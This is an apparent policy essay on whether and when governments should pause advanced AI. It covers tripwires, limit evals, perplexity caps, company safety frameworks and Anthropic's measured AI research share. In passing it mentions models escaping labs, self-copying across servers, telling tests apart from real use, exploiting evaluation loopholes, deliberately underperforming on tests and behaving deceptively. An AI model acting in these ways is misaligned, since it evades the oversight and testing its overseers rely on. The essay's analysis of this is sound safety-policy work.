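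The example assumes that the measure works perfectly and costs the same whenever the government takes it. The 0.9% limit rises to 1.8% if the measure would remove only half of the danger, and to 9.1% if it would remove only a tenth, so a weak measure is easier to put off. The example also assumes that the year's research gives a definite answer. If the research has only an even chance of giving one, and the government acts anyway when it gets no answer, the limit falls to 0.45%.

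The most important assumption is that the government will still be able and willing to act when the year is over. If the danger is real, losing the ability to act leads to the same catastrophe, only later. So the chance of losing it plus the chance that disaster strikes first must stay below 0.9%.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who wait for clear evidence will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The students had plenty of evidence, but they were afraid of looking foolish in front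 of people who seemed calm.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will be embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never have such an alarm, and that people would be able to dispute every sign until very near the end.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to provide the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These two cases cannot show how often experts are wrong, and Yudkowsky does not claim that they do. He thinks a breakthrough feels equally distant to most experts whether it is two years away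 or fifty. At one conference, he asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

Part of Yudkowsky's prediction now looks wrong. He thought fear of embarrassment would keep people from talking about advanced AI as imminent, but by 2026 company heads were warning the Security Council about it. His prediction that people would keep arguing has held up better, since the White House heard the same warnings and saw no reason to pause. The comparison with fire also leaves out the consequences of a false alarm. People tolerate false fire alarms because they only have to stand outside for ten minutes. A pause requires a much larger sacrifice, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence than an alarm before starting one.

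### Would a warning shot be enough?

Some people hope that a limited disaster will prompt action when an alarm cannot. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise against relying on this. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, for example, companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Smaller signs 
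lose their effect with repetition, so an AI's first attempt to escape in a laboratory makes the news but a more competent attempt a year later gets less attention.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. After Covid-19, experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, yet in August 2025 scientists in much of the world could still do research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock seems to help whoever has a plan ready. NASA did learn from the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, but its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the probable causes, which AI developers cannot yet do with a model.

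*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of two competitors racing to build advanced AI. In the model, a disaster harms both competitors, whoever causes it. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse therefore lowers the value of winning and of losing by the same amount, which leaves the advantage of going first unchanged. If each competitor thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning even speeds up the race, because each becomes more anxious to get there first. The result holds only if the winner takes nearly everything and the rules stay the same. A warning shot severe enough to make governments impose liability would slow the race in the model too, and most people who put their hopes in warning shots have that kind of response in mind.

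The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have helped prompt twenty countries to call for mandatory testing that September, but those governments did not ask for any limit on development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as an open question what makes a warning shot lead to effective change, and suggests studying past cases.

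### How governments could lose the option to act

By the time a government recognises the danger, it may no longer be able to do much about it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett quoted earlier) examines how that could happen. He considers a system in which states would ban training above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make such a system harder or impossible, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

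| What the development weakens | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | – | Too many existing chips go untracked; chip-making spreads to more producers | Cheats get round the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Training gets more efficient; new methods need much less of it | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | – |
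| Absence of dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without people | – | – |
| Political support | – | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries or war breaks out | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states will not enforce the rules |

Controlling chips is feasible for now, because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But smugglers leave no records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and armies may not let rivals inspect their chips. If states stopped trusting the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they are off, which would also end the use of safe AI.

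Limits on training weaken as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how much less they need each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the higher rate. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to police home computers. Developers might also split a large run among many sites that are each too small to monitor, or make a permitted model more capable by letting it run for longer.

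The most serious change comes when someone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which is much harder than monitoring training alone. If the model could also copy itself from server to server and earn enough money to pay for them, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

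Political support for restraint could disappear while restraint was still technically possible. Voters may come to rely on AI at work and at home, investors will have built data centres on the assumption of further progress, and AI companies will lobby against limits. Rival powers find inspection hard to accept, although the United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspection of nuclear sites.

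Barnett finds no clear point of no return, so he recommends acting early with steps that don't halt AI development. He wants governments to require location trackers on new chips, favour renting computing power over selling chips to small buyers, keep chip-making concentrated, fund research on monitoring, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information between the United States and China.

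Barnett gives no probabilities, but the example shows that even small ones can matter. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, a 1% chance of losing the option within the year is enough to rule out waiting. That doesn't mean governments should pause at once, since cheap preparation might lower that chance and leave time to learn. A pause also might not keep the option open. If a government stops large training runs but lets researchers keep making training more efficient, one of the changes that Barnett thinks almost impossible to reverse will continue. And if nobody can tell when the option will be lost, the same argument for acting now can be made every year, which is a reason to ask how fast each of the fifteen developments is moving.

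### What waiting could gain

The clearest benefit of waiting is that rules can be better matched to the actual danger. The 2023 open letter set its threshold at GPT-4, and developers have since gone several generations past it without a catastrophe. A law that froze AI at that level would have blocked only models that caused no such harm, though its supporters could reply that the time was meant for writing safety protocols. Amodei writes that many early arguments about misalignment assumed an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal, but his company's researchers found that models take on a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from. Officials who wrote rules for a single-minded AI might have missed the problems that these personas create.

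The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, and those that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

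How much this favours waiting depends on whether early measures become entrenched. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a measure designed today would stop only 90% of catastrophes, while one designed after a year of learning would stop them all. If the government could never replace the first measure, it should wait if q is below about 11%, twelve times the original limit. If it could replace the measure after a year by paying for a second one, the limit drops to 1.1%. Nearly all of the benefit of waiting for a better rule comes from the difficulty of changing a bad one, so making the law expire after a year would remove most of that benefit.

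False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Amodei thinks the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025, he says, politicians had turned from the risks of AI to its opportunities. That shift did happen, but he offers little evidence that the calls caused it. A change of government in Washington and heavy investment would also explain it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence suggests that the public did not shift in the same way.

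The worry about credibility is still fair. If the 10% estimate is right, nine in ten such measures will have been unnecessary. The public will have trouble recognising the one that was needed, because a pause that prevents a catastrophe looks much like an unnecessary one. Wilmshurst's objection to preventive war also applies here.

Waiting also gives safety researchers more capable models to study. Bostrom's case for pausing late rests on this, and Amodei supports it indirectly when he says that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how hard it is to predict their behaviour from first principles. If theory is a poor guide, researchers have to experiment on real systems. But they may learn less than they hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.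 Waiting also conflicts with Barnett's argument, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it after training, when the model already exists and nobody can prove that it has been deleted.

### What to do when evidence is missing

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as new as AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press. He thinks a long chain of argument about extinction gives only an illusion of predictability, and that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander replied in the blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would know almost nothing about what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

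Estimates of the risk based on past experience depend on which experience people choose to count. Alexander observes that perhaps a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one, and by his account the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions and exploded on the tenth. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been one in ten, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

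Alexander's argument works against anyone who treats ignorance of a risk as evidence that the risk is low. It is weaker against a more careful version of Cowen's view, in which nobody can foresee the effects of a pause either. Someone who accepts that view still has to compare the harm from pausing mistakenly with the harm from mistakenly not pausing, and ask which mistake could be undone.

The evidence on loss of control is thin, as this dispute supposes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds "weak plausibility" for most of the components that such a catastrophe would need. It concludes that the uncertainty is large enough to justify continued research, and recommends that governments treat this risk separately from misuse when they make policy. The two risks may well need different standards of proof. For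 misuse, several companies have already acted on doubt alone. According to Bengio and colleagues, they added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That standard was sensible because the safeguards imposed a fairly small burden.

Researchers have disagreed about how high the standard of evidence should be for laws. In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that if policymakers want to make highly committal policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answered that industries have often used such demands to delay regulation. It prints three quotations without names and asks readers to guess the subject. They come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a 1990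 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill. The paper also points out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose.

The quotations are hard to tell apart, but a demand for evidence can be an excuse in one case and good advice in another. Doctors in 1965 could count lung cancer cases among smokers, whereas there are no past human extinctions to count. The paper's better argument is that companies hold most of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may therefore wait indefinitely.

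Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They list fifteen process rules for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules do little harm if the danger turns out not to be real, and they produce the evidence that many people say is missing. Critics fear that these rules would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that heavier regulation was needed.

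Little disagreement remains on this point. By July 2025 Bommasani's group was itself asking governments to require more disclosure from AI companies, and Barnett wants mandatory reporting too. The remaining dispute is over substantive rules, such as a pause. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone such rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. In the two-period example, it is decisive only while the combined chance of disaster and of losing the ability to act stays below the limit. Officials cannot estimate that chance without knowing who has the chips, how quickly training is getting cheaper and what the newest models can do.

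## Writing a trigger in advance

A government that is waiting for better evidence can decide now what evidence it would act on. It can do this with an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a named capability, named protections or a halt will follow. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that people can support such a promise without agreeing on how near the danger is. People who expect the capability next year expect strong protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive think they are agreeing to little more than some tests.

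That agreement lasts only if both groups would recognise the event when it happened. So a draft trigger has to specify the threat, what people will observe, who will measure it, what level sets off the trigger and what happens then.

### From a threat to a tripwire

Karnofsky's main example starts from the fear that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make such weapons. He calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person step-by-step advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

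If a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its files, because anyone with the files can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or keep the model.

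In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. A model would cross one if it could:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
- help a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of those kinds;
- make professional persuasion much more cost-effective, for example by changing more votes per dollar;
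- greatly improve the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources;
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and would be hard to make safe. If a cheap protection would remove the danger, developers should adopt it at once instead of waiting for a trigger. He also looked for threats with some real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. At the $10 million a life used earlier, those sums correspond to 10,000 and 1,000 deaths. That bar is sensible for making a company guard its model but too low for a year-long national pause, which cost almost $1 trillion in the worked example before counting any lost medicine.

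All six tripwires are capabilities rather than signs of misalignment, so someone who mainly fears loss of control has to rely on the last one, AI research, as an early warning.

### The hardest test anyone could run

In the ideal test of the weapons tripwire, researchers would give capable people with no relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. A second group would try without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over chat, to find out where advice helps most. They could then turn the expert's answers into quick automated tests. The cheapest option is to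 ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

A model that cannot answer the questions in an inexpensive test is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that answers them all may still be a poor one. As models improve and start to pass, the results stop being reassuring, but they are not a clear warning either.

Karnofsky's remedy is the limit eval, the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passed might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act accordingly.

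A model's failure is still only weak evidence of safety, as with any evaluation, and a model that passes might have memorised similar problems. Limit evals are also slow because it takes time to recruit volunteers and let them work, so a developer may have a stronger model ready before the results arrive.

### What a trigger could watch

A test score is only one candidate. The table compares it with four others.

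| What people watch | How early it comes | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Fairly easy, by counting chips and hours | Train more efficiently, or add capability afterwards |
| Capability score | After training, often before release | Easy for simple tests, slow and costly for hard ones | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
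| Share of AI research done by AI | Once a developer uses the model in its own work | Hard, because people and models work together | Change the definition of who did the work |
| Observed misalignment | At any time, or never | Hard, because incidents have several explanations | Stop looking, or train away the visible signs |
| Actual harm | Last | Easy to see, harder to trace to a model | Dispute the cause |

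Compute is the earliest sign of danger but the least reliable. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed limit on compute permits stronger and stronger models. Actual harm is the most convincing sign, but it is useless as a trigger for a danger that allows no second attempt. It makes sense to use compute to choose which models get expensive tests, and to use the test results to decide what happens to those models.

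A trigger tied to misalignment penalises the developer that looks hardest for bad behaviour, because that developer will find the most and have to stop first. Such a trigger needs outside investigators, or a rule that every developer must look equally hard.

The share of research done by AI bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, together with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The share alone could mislead, because AI might do most of the routine work while people still determine how fast research moves, or AI might do only a small share that includes the idea that makes the next model far better.

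### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

Another possible measure is perplexity. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how good those predictions are on text that was not in the training data. A perplexity of 2 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it had narrowed each token down to two equally likely candidates. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

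loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another. If the losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

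Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, set using perplexity and other measurements. They would cross the first limit only after reaching a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models, and the next limit would then apply. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

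Perplexity stays useful for longer than most tests of particular tasks, on which models soon reach full marks. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. It also falls when developers get more out of the same chips, a gain that a compute cap doesn't capture. For that reason, a staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

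Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the exchange of data, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which are set out in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. Developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, presumably because a model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended.

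Kaplan supported the first point by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly. Pachocki acknowledges that a loss limit can miss such improvements. He also concedes that each company measures loss on its own data, so a common limit would not yet mean the same thing from one company to another.

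These objections rule out using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki did not propose that. A harder problem is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do at a given loss. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects abilities that change the field to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them.

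A limit on loss is therefore a poor tripwire for biological weapons, because people already know what they fear and can test for it. It is more useful against dangers that nobody can describe yet, because it restrains general progress until monitoring improves. People who want concrete evidence before the government acts will dislike it for that reason.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a trigger goes off for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the trigger would go off for 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be true.

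A test that caught every dangerous model would raise the chance that a flagged model is dangerous to only 34%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% would help more, raising it to 68%, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. If a second test of the same quality also flags the model, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, the chance is 77%. But a rule that requires both tests to flag a model would catch only 64% of the dangerous ones.

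Whether a 30% chance of danger justifies acting depends on the measure. If we ignore the option of waiting to learn more, a measure that would remove the danger completely passes the earlier cost test at 30% when the catastrophe would cost at least 3.4 times as much as the measure. If the trigger does not go off, the chance of danger drops to about 1.2%, and the measure is still worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about 86 times as much. So this trigger can change the decision only when the ratio is between 3.4 and 86. At 1,000 to 1, the ratio in the earlier example, the government should act whether or not the trigger goes off. Cheap protections should not wait for the trigger, as Karnofsky says, and the most expensive measures would not be justified even if it went off.

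False alarms also add up. If developers release ten safe models in a year and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. A trigger that imposes a worldwide pause after a single alarm would probably do so within the year, even though none of the models was dangerous.

### How far ahead to set the level

A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level goes off too late unless the response is instant. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every four months and that the response takes a year. Capability doubles three times during the response, so it ends up eight times higher than when the trigger went off. The trigger must therefore sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

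trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

One suitable scale is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a professional. KIberblick quotes METR's latest estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If danger began at tasks that take a professional 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the trigger in the four-month example would be 250 hours.

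| Situation, with capability doubling every four months unless stated | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|
| Response takes one month | 84% of the dangerous level |
| Response takes a year | 1/8 |
| Response takes a year, and evaluators test only every three months | about 1/13 |
| Response takes a year, and capability doubles every two months | 1/64 |
| Response takes five years | about 1/33,000 |

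The last row might describe a treaty that nobody has begun to negotiate. A trigger that low would have been met long ago, so negotiators have to start without one. In the first row, a government has already passed the law, trained the inspectors and agreed the terms, so it can wait until models are nearly dangerous. Preparation lets a government wait longer before it restricts anything, which should also appeal to opponents of a pause.

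These figures assume that people know where the dangerous level is. If their estimate could be off by a factor of two, they should halve the trigger again. Karnofsky recommends this kind of buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest a tripwire is near.

A lower trigger also has a drawback. A model at one eighth of the dangerous level is safe by assumption, and critics will say so when a model reaches the trigger. A trigger with stages is easier to defend, in which one eighth starts the slow preparations and only a much higher level halts training.

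### Who measures, and what happens next

Under OpenAI's proposal, each company would measure itself using its own private data. Neither of OpenAI's two essays mentions outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), while Kaplan's reply suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

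Giving an outside evaluator access to the evidence does not mean that others can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, since publication might speed up the race that a trigger is supposed to restrain. But outsiders then have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR calls open to several interpretations. A trigger that leads to a pause would need an official who can see all the evidence and has no stake in what it shows.

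The drafters must also specify the response. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, addresses the problem that a company that pauses alone falls behind. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who also pause related work. They resume only when they have analysed the capability that caused the failure, taken precautions and met specified safety thresholds. In one version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In others, the developers sign an agreement, or a single auditor tests all their models.

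The scheme includes an exit condition, which many calls for a pause lack. A false alarm would be more disruptive, though, because one faulty test stops several companies at once. The developers would need a quick way to repeat a disputed test.

### Promises that are too vague to break

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, the documents that contain their if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and a framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover only the written frameworks, and a company's behavior may be better or worse.

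Many of the thresholds depend on undefined words. Several companies, for example, promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a rare exception. It is met when a model produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which testers can break through them.

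On promises to halt, no company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four that reached 50% each left a large gap:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" level, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker wording about models it had released.
- Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so it could continue if a rival's model already made the same harm possible.
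- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Some vagueness is honest, because nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. But companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a commitment that says only what the developer "may" do is hard to violate. Drafters can admit uncertainty and still be precise by setting an exact level and a date to review it.

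### Levels that move as they come near

A company can remove even a precise threshold before having to comply with it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues caution that such changes can reflect learning, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do if the company gives no reasons.

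Anthropic was more open about its change. The company had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitments to pause even if other companies did not. In an updated version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues treat this as a change that Anthropic explained.

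Defenders of the change say such policies were meant to show that the approach worked and so lead to regulation that bound everybody, not to make one company stop while its rivals continued. Political support fell far short of what advocates had hoped for, and under those conditions, they argue, a lone pause might hand the lead to less careful developers and hardly lower the risk. Critics reply that the policy read like an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written "only if others do the same" if it had meant that.

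The earlier text gives each side some support. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. That exception depended on what a rival had actually done. The defence is a strong argument about what a company should do now, but it is less convincing as an account of what readers had been entitled to expect.

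Incentives make this kind of retreat likely. A promise to halt is easy to make while the trigger is far away, but it is harder to keep once the trigger is close, because by then the company has investors and customers who expect the next model. A law, or a promise that binds all the leading developers, is more likely to survive. Some campaigners conclude that the effort spent on voluntary triggers should have gone into rules that slow AI directly, such as liability for harm or limits on data centres. Defenders of if-then commitments answer that campaigns for an immediate pause achieved even less, while testing models and adding safeguards has changed how companies behave.

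### Have we already passed the triggers of 2020?

Some people argue that we should keep the promises we would have made a few years ago. In 2020, for example, somebody might have committed to halting AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. They say models have since done such things or come close, so developers should stop until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They consider coming close enough because they think developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone is sure.

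This argument guards against people's tendency to get used to each new sign as it arrives. Asking what they would have said in 2020 is a way to recover their earlier judgement.

The best reply is that the 2020 conditions were guesses about what would accompany danger, and some were poor. Suppose deceptive behaviour in tests would appear in 90% of worlds where AI is dangerous and 60% of worlds where it is safe. Observing it would raise a 5% chance of danger only to about 7%. Anyone who writes a commitment retroactively also knows which conditions have been met, and can easily choose those and forget the rest.

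But people could give the same reply every time a trigger went off, and then no trigger would ever bind. Whether the reply is justified depends on what they have learned since they set the trigger. If experiments had shown that deception in tests has a harmless cause, that would be a good reason to drop it as a trigger. They would have a much weaker reason if they had learned only that models behaved deceptively and no disaster followed, just as nine safe shuttle flights were little evidence that the tenth would be safe.

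Drafters can prepare for this dispute by writing down, next to the trigger, what evidence would justify moving it and who outside the company must approve the change. They can also bar changes once models come close to the trigger. In the example with a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level, the trigger might be locked once models reach one sixteenth of that level, which would happen four months before they reach the trigger.

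## Reading signs of dangerous capability

Almost every proposed trigger includes three capabilities: building better AI, attacking computer systems and helping people make biological weapons. By late 2026, AI models had reached, or nearly reached, levels at which leading companies had once said they would act. But those companies hold most of the evidence, and much of it measures something slightly different from the danger people have in mind.

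### How much of its research Anthropic leaves to Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

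A Claude model may overrate Claude's contribution, and written records capture code better than the conversations in which people settle on an idea. But if the company rated February's work the same way, overrating would have inflated both figures, so the rise is more informative than the level.

The steep rise does not show that progress is accelerating. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve and Claude's ability improves at a constant rate. If the share of tasks Claude can do took six months to climb from 1% to 26%, it would reach 74% in less than five more months, because most tasks are of middling difficulty.

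Figures for code are even higher. By June, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported that in an October securities filing, the company put the share at over 90% for September and said each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research is much smaller. In August, when Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

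Most of the difference comes from the parts of research that AI does not speed up. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and Claude makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and decide what the results mean.

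Anthropic has also tested Claude on one of those slower parts, choosing what to do next. The Next Web reported that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This measures the capability people fear more directly than a count of lines of code does, but it does not show that Claude could run a research programme.

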